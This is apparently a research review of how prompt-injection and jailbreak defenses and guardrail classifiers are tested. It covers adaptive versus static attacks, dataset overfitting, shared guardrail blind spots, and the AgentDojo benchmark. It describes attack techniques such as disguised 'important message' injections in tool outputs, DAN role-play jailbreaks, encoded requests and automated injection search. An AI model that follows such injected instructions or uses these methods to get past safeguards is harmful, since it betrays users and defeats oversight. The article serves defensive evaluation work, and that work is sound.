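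Developers responded by running more adaptive tests. The share of new defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Many developers had reused, unchanged, an attack that beat an earlier defense, so a published adaptive attack can become another fixed test. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate the work of adapting attacks to each defense, although AutoAttack, a standard suite of automated attacks, later became a common benchmark for image classifiers.

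Nicholas Carlini worked on all four of these studies, so the results may partly reflect his unusual skill as an attacker, but other groups have obtained similar results. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a separate study in which attacks got past all eight prompt injection defenses tested. The 2020 attacks were also easy to check because Tramèr and colleagues released their code, and in all but one case the defense's developers agreed that the attack worked.

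### Why training on stored attacks failed

A developer who trains on a fixed collection solves roughly this problem:

minimize over θ: Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, xᵢ is an ordinary input, yᵢ is the right answer, δᵢ is the attacker's alteration and ℓ measures the error. Each δᵢ was computed beforehand, usually against a different model. Training can bring the sum close to zero by teaching the model to recognize those alterations, and the formula doesn't penalize it for failing on others.

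Adversarial training in the stronger sense puts the attacker inside the formula:

minimize over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

At each step, an attack program searches for the worst alteration of size ε or less against the current model. Training then adjusts the weights to withstand that alteration, and the search starts again. For the film magazine's chatbot, the first method would mean training it on 500 known tricks, while the second would mean hiring someone to find a new trick after every round of training.

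Of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined, the one that used adversarial training with a thorough inner search kept 47% accuracy under attack. Four others, tested on the same images with the same limit on alteration, fell to between 0% and 9%. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defenses that built on adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because their inner search was too weak to find the model's real mistakes.

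Even done well, adversarial training protects only against the kind of alteration its search explores. For images, ε defines the limits of that search. Text has no such boundary, since an attacker can change a request's wording, language, format or pretext and still ask for the same thing. According to *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adversarial training for language models stays brittle when its generated examples cover too few strategies. The inner search also takes a lot of computation, since a training run would have to repeat an attack as slow as GCG many thousands of times.

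### Overfitting, bad odds or both

Nasr and colleagues think public attack collections are small enough to create a high risk of overfitting, and they observe that the defenses that stop almost everything in a public test set often give way most easily to a new attack. Overfitting is plausible, but the jump from 2% to 96% doesn't prove it.

Suppose a filter has not overfitted and stops 99% of attacks of every kind. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 800 of them gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or 99.97%. The attack success rate would be 1% on a fixed test and nearly 100% under search, the same pattern as for a filter that had memorized the test. The two columns of the table measure different things because a fixed attack gets one try per scenario and the search gets hundreds.

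Attacks written without knowledge of the defense would be a fairer test of overfitting, and the human competition comes close to providing them. In the MELON challenge, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defense and 0.4% with it. MELON therefore seems to stop most new attacks, though a determined attacker can beat it. In the Spotlighting and PromptGuard challenges, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with the defense than without it (43.7% versus 28.8% for Spotlighting, and 23.8% versus 9.3% for PromptGuard).

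These comparisons are rough because each rests on a single task, different people may have entered the two versions, and repeated submissions of a working text raise the rates. But they suggest that Spotlighting and PromptGuard had little effect on new attacks, which is consistent with overfitting, while MELON was mainly vulnerable to persistent attackers. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defenses against prompt injection, provides more direct evidence of overfitting, since defenses that work on one benchmark often fail on others even when no attacker adapts to them.

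A deployer's risk also depends on who is attacking. If 990 of 1,000 attackers pasted in the AgentDojo template and 10 ran a full search, then at the rates in the table about 307 would succeed against undefended Gemini and about seven against Gemini with PIGuard, though those seven may be the ones who know what to steal. The mix is invented, but it illustrates why Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their study measures how weak a defense is at its worst, not what an average company will lose.

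The search had a budget of 800 queries, but successful attacks on Gemini took a median of only 14 with Spotlighting, 21 with PromptGuard and 46 with PIGuard. A real attacker often can't see how a company's agent reacts, let alone its filter's confidence score. But anyone can download PromptGuard or PIGuard and practice in private before attacking a company that uses it.

Nasr and colleagues did not test whether one text would beat several different defenses. They attacked each defense separately, with texts developed for that defense. Their results show that one method can break many defenses if the attacker runs a new search for each. If the defenses shared a correlated blind spot, one search would be enough for all of them. The study also had no comparison group of defenses whose developers had avoided public test sets, so it can't show that shared testing made these defenses weak.

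### Retests in 2026

Static testing remains common, though some developers are now more careful about what they infer from it. *RAISED* (2026), a way of training agents against prompt injection, claims robustness only to static attacks. It also reports an adaptive attack that was mostly unsuccessful, but does not treat this as evidence of robustness because the attack might have failed to learn. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reran its attack process against its finished guard, which cut the attack success rate from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on private data, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for the hardest category. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, had some success against most defenses that had stopped static attacks.

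*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest attack campaigns. Most of the team works at Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. They hid three secrets in the instructions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, turned off the model's own safety filters and tested nine defense configurations. The attacker, also built on Gemini, sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and made more than 20,000 attempts in total. It refined attacks that had partly worked, looked for patterns in the refusals and regularly tried new approaches.

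After 25 rounds, most of the defenses looked respectable. Then they gave way one after another, usually in a single jump after a long stretch of near-zero scores:

| Defense | Round in which the secrets came out |
|---|---|
| Screening of the user's input | 39 |
| Rules against revealing credentials | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
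| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |

The two configurations with an output filter were the only ones that never leaked their hidden instructions. The filter is ordinary program code that checks each reply for pieces of those instructions and blocks the reply if it finds any. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although they describe six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000.

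The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because Deep and colleagues detected leaks by looking for the same kind of exact text match that the filter blocks. A leak that got past the filter would usually have escaped the scoring too. They acknowledge that a secret in code, or spelled out letter by letter, could evade both. The scoring also gave the attacker no incentive to develop such tricks, because they would have earned no points.

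Their data also contain a result that favors layering. With every defense except the output filter switched on, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. Leaking one whole secret would have scored 0.30, so none of the three leaked in full. Several defenses that each failed alone therefore withstood 500 rounds of attacks when combined, at least by this measure.

Some independent evidence supports enforcing rules outside the model, as the output filter does. Progent checks each action an agent tries to take against a list of permissions. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent cut the ASR on AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that a hand-written attack aimed at Progent itself reached only 2.6%. They used a small open model and one attack template, and they warn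 that developers of similar systems have relied mostly on static tests, just as the developers of the twelve defenses did.

Newer models resist attacks much better, but how well still depends on the attacker. In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that static prompt injections had largely stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. But even the most robust model they tested resisted teams of cooperating AI attackers in only 66% of scenarios once the attackers had used their full budget.

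Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how attackers' success grows over repeated attempts. Their benchmark, presented at the ICML conference, has 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or judging a paper fairly. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked and defended, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, while the defender started fresh each time. In the first round, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By round 15 it had reached 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and it was still rising.

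More attempts alone would raise the attack success rate somewhat, as with the filter that stops 99% of attacks. To separate persistence from learning, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers no memory of their earlier rounds. On three scenarios, attackers with memory won 13 of 36 contests and those without it won none, although both had 15 attempts. In another experiment, letting the defender remember the conversation cut the attack success rate from 57% to 31%, so having the defender start fresh favors the attacker.

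This benchmark also offers some evidence on whether defenses fail together, which the retest of the twelve could not. Claude and GPT-5.4 had similar overall scores but different weaknesses. In repeat tests of the password scenario, attackers succeeded in 30 of 60 contests against Claude, 6 against GPT-5.4 and 3 against Gemini. When the attack was a forged change to a paper's review scores, they succeeded in 26 of 60 against Gemini, 1 against GPT-5.4 and none against Claude. Littlewood and Miller hoped deliberately different designs would produce this pattern, where inputs that are hard for one system are easy for another.

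Jain and colleagues then replayed 62 successful attacks unchanged. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 12% of trials on the other two. However, attacks developed against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed against Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only six of 114. The first figure rests on just 12 attacks, but it suggests that an attack is more likely to work on many systems if it is developed against the one that is hardest to beat.

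## Guardrail classifiers trained and tested on the same public collections

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers hundreds of tries per scenario, so the high success rates may reflect persistence as much as overfitting. Guardrail classifiers allow a cleaner test of overfitting because they classify each text once. A researcher can train one on some public collections and compare its score on those with its score on a collection left out of training, without adapting any attack.

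### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026) ran this test in *When Benchmarks Lie* on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They include AdvBench, HarmBench, WildJailbreak, several prompt injection collections, and ordinary text such as emails from the energy company Enron.

Fomin first fed each prompt to an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded its activations, the 4,096 numbers that the model's last layer produces at the end of the user's message. A linear probe then turned these numbers into a score between 0 and 1:

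s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h(x) + b)))

Here h(x) is the list of activations for prompt x. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that malicious prompts score high and harmless ones score low. A probe is one of the simplest guardrail classifiers, but it can use whatever the much larger language model has computed about the prompt.

Fomin tested the probe in two ways. The first was ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts together, splits them into five parts, and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing. The second was leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains the probe on all the datasets except one and tests it on that one. This took 17 rounds because Fomin merged two datasets that share a setup.

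The main measure was AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt M gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt H, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(s(M) > s(H)) + ½ P(s(M) = s(H))

A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the score at which the guardrail blocks a prompt.

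The AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin repeated the comparison on Gemma-3-27B and two Qwen models. All four models had an AUC above 0.99 under cross-validation, which fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points on held-out datasets. The AUC was 0.997 on the official test sets that come with six of the datasets, so those test sets did not reveal the drop.

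The pooled figure may exaggerate the loss a little. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so AUC can't be calculated for each dataset separately. Fomin had to pool the scores of 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may not match. But accuracy on single datasets fell too. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, it fell from 99.5% on the official test set to 79.4% when the probe was trained without Mosscap data. It fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on another collection, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on a third.

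The probe did worst on HarmBench, detecting 42.8% of its prompts when that dataset was left out of training, compared with 90.8% for AdvBench. About 100 of the 400 prompts in Fomin's copy are presumably HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, which hardly look malicious. Even if the probe missed all of them, they would account for fewer than half of the misses. The HarmBench figure also depends on where the activations are read, and it rose to 65.0% when they were read a few word fragments later.

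Leave-one-dataset-out testing can overstate how well a classifier generalizes if any of the remaining datasets are closely related to the one left out, and many public attack corpora are related. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, detection across the two fell from 71% to 45%, so training on each had helped the probe detect attacks from the other.

### What a probe can learn instead of attacks

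In Fomin's collection, every Enron email is harmless and every Mosscap prompt is malicious. The Mosscap prompts all begin with the same instruction to guard a secret password. A probe can therefore classify both datasets correctly by recognizing emails and that instruction, without learning anything about attacks. This shortcut also works under cross-validation, because the test folds contain other examples from the same two datasets.

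The activations contain enough information to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained another classifier to do this across the 18 datasets, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with a baseline of 5.6%.

To find out whether the probe relied on such clues, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features. Only a few dozen of these are active at a time, and each ideally stands for one concept. For each feature j, Fomin calculated

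r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

where w_j is the feature's weight after training on everything and w_j^(−i) its weight after training without dataset i. If a weight of 10 shrinks to 0.3 once a certain dataset is gone, r is 0.03, and the feature owed nearly all its value to that dataset. Fomin labeled a feature a shortcut if r was below 0.5. That applied to 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and to 22 of 50 on Gemma. The cutoff is arbitrary, and moving it between 0.3 and 0.7 changes the share on Llama from 14% to 56%.

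If shortcuts were the whole problem, removing them should help. Fomin tried seven remedies:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on unseen datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against an adversary that guesses the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Give prompts from small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
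| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | about 0 |
| Switch off the shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of them came close to closing the gap. The second is the most informative because it helped on one dataset and hurt on another. It raised detection of LLMail, a set of injections written as emails, by 21.4 points, as one would expect if the probe had learned from Enron that emails are safe. But it lowered detection of InjecAgent, where the injections sit in tool output, by 34.4 points. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The clues that identify a dataset seem to overlap with the clues that identify an attack, so a developer can't simply delete the dataset clues.

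Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 14 shortcut features on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated. Some of the gap may instead arise because a new dataset often contains a new kind of attack as well as a new format. The results also vary oddly between models. When InjecAgent was held out, the probe on Llama detected 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

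Fomin's result is good evidence for overfitting, but it has little to do with sharing. Drawing the training and test prompts from the same source inflates the score, which could also happen to a company that trained and tested a classifier on its own secret collection.

### Detectors that carry over and detectors that don't

Other researchers have since held out kinds of attack instead of datasets, with mixed results. The detector in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) classified every prompt correctly in a random tenth of its data. Its accuracy was 75.5% when three types of attack were left out of training. The prompts came from shared templates, and 70.1% of the random test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt, so the perfect score is very little evidence that the detector works on unfamiliar prompts.

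*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. When trained on three families of these attacks and tested on the fourth, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks on average and raised no false alarms. *BASIS* (2026) likewise found that a probe trained on one of six types of prompt injection could recognize the other five.

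These two results show that a detector can generalize well beyond the attacks it trained on, but they come from easier tests than Fomin's. All of AdvGuard's attacks have the same goal, and its harmless test prompts came from the same pool as its harmless training prompts. A detector could do well on such a test by learning what that pool looks like and flagging everything else.

A detector of that sort would have trouble with harmless text from anywhere else, and Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found exactly this trouble. They measured detectors by their F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of blocked prompts that really are attacks) with recall R (the share of attacks that get blocked):

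F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One detector scored above 0.98 on held-out prompts from its own sources, but it blocked about a third of the harmless prompts about security that Shire and Kim had taken from other public collections. They chose difficult prompts, so an ordinary company would see fewer false alarms, but a help desk for programmers might see many.

Shire and Kim then tried to reduce false alarms by expanding the training data with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. False alarms almost disappeared on test prompts written in the same style as the added ones, but most remained on prompts from other sources, and adding more examples didn't help. The repair was incomplete in Popov and Littlewood's sense because it worked mainly on inputs that resembled the added examples.

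Classifiers sometimes miss new attacks because the blocking threshold is wrong for them. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that caught none of 60 prompts from an unfamiliar family of attacks when it blocked scores above 0.25, and all 60 when it blocked scores above 0.03. It may have ranked the attacks above much harmless text, but that ranking did not show where to set the threshold. The best threshold for Fomin's probes also varied, from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A deployer who sets the threshold on public data may therefore choose a poor one even if the classifier has learned something useful.

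Leave-one-dataset-out testing is becoming more common. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites an evaluation that combines it with a fixed, low false-alarm rate, and *CorrectGuard* (2026) used it on 13 datasets to test whether one model can predict another guardrail's mistakes.

### Ten guardrails and 145 new prompts

Fomin built the probes for the experiment. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) instead tested ten guardrails that companies can download, from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and others. Of the 1,445 test prompts, 1,300 came from public collections, including JailbreakBench and two sets of older jailbreaks, and 145 were new. The new prompts mostly hide a harmful purpose behind a professional one. In a typical example, a supposed penetration tester asks how to get around a login system.

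Every guardrail did worse on the new prompts. Young gives separate figures for nine of the ten, shown in the first three columns below. The last column is a rough estimate that does not come from Young and is explained after the table.

| Guardrail | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Gap in points | Estimated share of attacks caught, public → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% → 48% |
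| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59% → 50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% → 19% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 33% → 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% → 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49% → 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49% → 19% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84% → 38% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% → 30% |

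The estimate is necessary because the two sets have different shares of harmless prompts: about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts, but only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that allows nearly every prompt is right about most harmless prompts and wrong about most attacks, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if it is no worse at detecting attacks. Young also reports each guardrail's overall accuracy on harmless prompts. If that accuracy was the same in both sets, one can subtract the harmless prompts each guardrail classified correctly from its total correct answers to find how many attacks it caught. Because the new set has only 10 harmless prompts, an error in this assumption can change the new figures by at most about seven percentage points.

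The 26-point gap nearly vanishes for LlamaGuard-3-8B, which caught about a fifth of the attacks in either set. The loss grows slightly for Qwen3Guard, which caught nine in ten attacks on the public prompts but three in ten on the new ones, and fell from first place to fifth. The three guardrails that did best on public prompts lost between 39 and 61 points. This would be expected if high public scores came partly from fitting public prompts, but also if the new prompts were harder, since a guardrail that catches few attacks to begin with has little to lose.

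Young recommends paying more attention to generalization than to overall accuracy, and singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for its small gap. That seems generous, since the model caught half of the attacks in both sets. Overall, it detected 49.9% of attacks and let 12.5% through. The rest were apparently responses in which Young's software could find no verdict, and which counted as errors. In about a ninth of its responses, the model began to answer the prompt instead of classifying it.

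The new set is small, but Young puts its margin of error at about eight points, far less than the biggest gaps. A more serious problem is that the person running the test wrote the new prompts while considering what might get through. They also differ in style from the public ones. JailbreakBench contains direct requests for a defamatory article or a phishing email, whereas the new prompts are polite and include reasons. Some are hardly attacks. Young's borderline examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and one from a toxicology student about the symptoms of common poisons. Young counted nearly all the borderline prompts as attacks, but a good guardrail might well allow several of them.

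Young suggests that public test prompts may have been in the guardrails' training data, but says that the study can't prove it. One of the study's results is evidence against this being the main explanation. The guardrails were wrong on 9% to 28% of JailbreakBench's harmful prompts, depending on the topic, but on more than half of the prompts in the two older jailbreak collections. Those collections are just as public, and many of their prompts date from 2022 and 2023. If being public made a prompt easier to classify, the guardrails should have done well on these older prompts too.

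In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) kept the content constant by using the same 100 harmful requests in each test. An 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard blocked 72% of them in plain language. When they rewrote the requests in three formats that they believed were absent from the guardrail's training data, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%. The format alone caused the drop, although a guardrail may fail on an encoded request because it can't decode it, rather than because it overfitted to plain ones.

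*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a later test of Llama Prompt Guard 2, the successor to Meta's PromptGuard. The classifier flagged all three standard jailbreak phrases used as a check but none of 19 new bundles of files containing attacks, and it was at least 99% confident each time. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the bundles contained whole files, not just the attacker's instructions, and the classifier saw only the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of each. According to the paper, the result doesn't show what effect the training data had.

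A newer version of a classifier can score higher on a benchmark without protecting better. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, found that Llama Prompt Guard 2 had a higher AUC than its predecessor on a jailbreak benchmark (0.853 against 0.831) but was much worse at detecting some encoded attacks. The old version may have caught these partly because it gave high attack scores to prompts in general, since its best threshold on the benchmark was 0.9999. A deployer who upgraded because of the benchmark score would have lost some protection without noticing.

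### The attacks that most guardrails missed

In Young's data, at least seven of the ten guardrails got the same 291 prompts wrong. Since the new set has only 145 prompts, at least 146 of the 291 must have come from the public collections. Young describes the 291 as mostly role-play jailbreaks, such as the "DAN" prompts that tell a chatbot to act as a model without rules, along with requests that claim to be for research. Developers have known about DAN since the early days of ChatGPT. The guardrails therefore shared a blind spot for attacks that anyone could have tested, and a gap in the public collections can't explain it.

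Whether 291 is a lot depends on how many there would be by chance. Suppose guardrail i misses an attack with probability mᵢ, and the ten guardrails fail independently. The probability that at least seven miss the same attack is

P(7 or more miss) = Σ over groups S of seven or more guardrails: Π(i in S) mᵢ × Π(i not in S) (1 − mᵢ)

Young's error rates on harmful prompts run from 18% for Qwen3Guard to 95.5% for an early LlamaGuard. If the ten guardrails failed independently at their published rates, the probability that seven or more would miss a given prompt would be about 0.149, or about 140 of Young's 935 harmful prompts. The actual number is about twice that. This is a rough calculation from published averages, not a result of Young's.

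The new prompts were harder than the public ones, which by itself makes failures coincide. But applying the table's estimated rates to each set separately raises the expected number of coinciding failures only to about 160. Among the public prompts alone, the expected number is roughly 75, and there were at least 146.

But the public prompts also vary widely in difficulty. The guardrails handled JailbreakBench's plain requests well and the old role-play prompts badly, so the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described must account for some of the overlap. Young doesn't report each guardrail's result on each prompt, so readers can't tell how much of the excess would remain after allowing for difficulty.

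Unreadable answers make the count even harder to interpret. A long role-play prompt that leads one guardrail to continue the role-play instead of giving a verdict may do the same to several, and Young's software would then record shared errors. In a real product, a missing verdict might block the prompt or let it through, depending on the deployer's settings. Several of the ten guardrails are also related. Three are versions of LlamaGuard, two are versions of ShieldGemma, two are versions of Granite Guardian, and NVIDIA's guardrail is built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

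Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set out to separate difficulty from the other causes of joint failure. They started from the formula for two safeguards that see the same input:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. If each safeguard fails 20% of the time, both fail 4% of the time when ρ is 0, and 12% of the time when ρ is 0.5.

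One study put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and attacked each one separately with the 100 harmful behaviors from JailbreakBench. The seven included a guard model, two probes, and a filter for improbable text. For comparison, two runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguard succeeded on much the same behaviors, with a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. In the pairs that didn't include the guard model, the difficulty of the behaviors accounted for 71% of the association.

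So two safeguards can appear to share a blind spot when the model behind them complies easily on certain topics. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that their attack generated different prompts for each safeguard, so the correlations are about topics and don't show that one prompt would get past both. The experiment covers only one model in detail, a weak one, and difficulty explained only about half as much on a better-defended model.

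One of their probes distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93, about the same as Fomin's probe on unseen datasets, but it blocked none of the prompts that the attack had optimized against it. Fomin likewise cautions that leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how well a classifier handles unfamiliar prompts, but not how well it resists an opponent who is working against it.

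Guardrails built for different purposes have different weaknesses. In Fomin's comparison, Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests and 15.2% of attempts to extract hidden information, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.7% and 100%, respectively. Using both would cover much of what either one misses. Both did poorly on injections hidden in emails, documents and other data, catching 27.4% and 37.3%, respectively. Llama Guard is a filter for harmful content, so its low score on injections probably has more to do with its purpose than with the tests it had to pass.

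Encoded attacks come closest to being a weakness that nearly all guardrails share. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guardrails against several kinds of attack and found that encoding the request, for instance in a simple cipher, reduced their performance the most. This is probably because small, fast classifiers can't decode the text. When Reflex-Guard added a step that decodes one common format before classification, detection of attacks in that format rose from 7% to 100%. A shared gap in the test sets is an unlikely cause, since many public collections include encoded attacks, and they make up 9% of the attacks in PIDS-Bench.

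## AgentDojo and the saturation of a fixed attack set

An agent is harder to test than a guardrail classifier, which judges one text at a time, because an agent reads a file or a web page, chooses its next step, and may carry out an attacker's instruction several steps later. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs built AgentDojo in 2024 to measure how often this happens. Nasr and colleagues used its scenarios to retest eight of the twelve defenses they studied. For some models the benchmark is now saturated, meaning that its built-in attacks fail so often that a useless defense scores about as well as a good one.

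### One test case from start to finish

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The original version has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, which are the things an attacker wants done. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives 240 cases for the workspace, 105 for Slack, 140 for travel and 144 for the bank, or 629 in all. The current version has over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

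In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The attacker wants the agent to send money to another account and mention one of the user's favorite foods. AgentDojo inserts the attack text into the bill, so the agent receives both when it calls a tool to read the file. In the main built-in attack, "important message", the text is written as a note from the user requesting that the model do another task first. If the agent obeys, it looks up a food in the list of past payments and sends the attacker's payment.

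Ordinary code then inspects the simulated bank's records. One function looks for the attacker's payment, and another checks whether the agent did what the user asked. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

The checks produce two measures of usefulness in addition to the ASR. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of cases with an injection in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.

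AgentDojo counts a partly successful attack as a failure. In one travel task, the attacker wants the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal data. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but the recorded attack success rate was 0%. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which proposes a defense, therefore adds a relaxed score that also counts incomplete attempts at the harmful action.

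A low ASR can also mean that the agent is incompetent. Command R+ had an ASR of 1% in 2024, but it completed only 25% of the user tasks when there was no attack. GPT-4o completed 69% and had an ASR of 48%.

An attack's success depends heavily on its exact wording. Three other built-in wordings succeeded against GPT-4o in only 4% to 6% of cases, and "important message" succeeded about half as often when it got the name of either the user or the model wrong. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a defense against one particular attack, and they wanted other researchers to keep adding new ones. Many testers have kept the default instead. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version published by the UK's AI Security Institute, includes only the "important message" attack.

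### The US government's test in January 2025

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, gave an early warning about AgentDojo's built-in attacks. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was among the models that best resisted those attacks.

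CAISI and its British counterpart developed new attacks against this model using a random subset of the workspace's user tasks, then tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest built-in attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The model therefore resisted a much narrower range of attacks than its score suggested. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking environments, although the testers had developed them only in the workspace.

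CAISI also found that making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80% across five injection tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Even an attack with a 10% chance of success per attempt would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts. The 80% average therefore suggests that in some cases the attack had almost no chance however often CAISI repeated it, and that success there would require a better attack text.

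CAISI released its bug fixes and some new injection tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted website. The stronger attacks remain private, according to Inspect Evals, so deployers who download the public test still get the wording that succeeded 11% of the time rather than the wording that succeeded 81%.

### A near-zero score with no defense at all

The "Important message" attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases in June 2024 and against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 7.3% in February 2025. In *AutoDojo*, it succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases. The case sets differ somewhat because *AutoDojo* leaves out the workspace, where agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's, but the decline is far too large for that to explain.

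The decline makes it nearly impossible to compare defenses on Haiku 4.5. Suppose an attack succeeds against an undefended model at rate p₀, and a defense stops a share d of the attacks that would have succeeded. In n test cases, the expected number of successful attacks is

n × p₀ × (1 − d)

AutoDojo uses 389 cases from AgentDojo. On GPT-4o-mini, where p₀ is 58.6%, a useless defense would let through 228 attacks, one that stops half would let through 114, and a perfect one would let through none. On Haiku 4.5, a useless defense would let through one attack and a perfect defense none. Every defense added to Haiku 4.5 therefore scores near zero whether or not it works, as with GPT-5 Mini in the retest of the twelve defenses.

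Protect AI's classifier appeared to make Haiku 4.5 less safe; the attack success rate (ASR) with the classifier was 2.8%. The classifier deletes sentences it considers suspicious, so it may have removed the parts of the attack that would have alerted the model. A deployer who looked only at the final ASR would have thought the classifier worked.

A test can also saturate because a simple defense can defeat it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) put two filters between the agent and its tools, one that strips unnecessary information from what the agent sends and one that cleans what the tools return. The filters stopped every attack in AgentDojo and three other public benchmarks. The paper treats this perfect score as evidence of flaws in the benchmarks, citing weak attacks, faulty success measures and bugs.

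### How AutoDojo writes new injections

AutoDojo keeps AgentDojo's environments but searches for new attack text instead of using a fixed set. The search starts from the built-in attack and the output of two published attack methods. In each round, AutoDojo shows a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which texts have worked best so far. The model suggests why the others failed and writes one new injection. AutoDojo then runs this injection against the defended agent and adds the result to the list of attempts. The search stops after six rounds.

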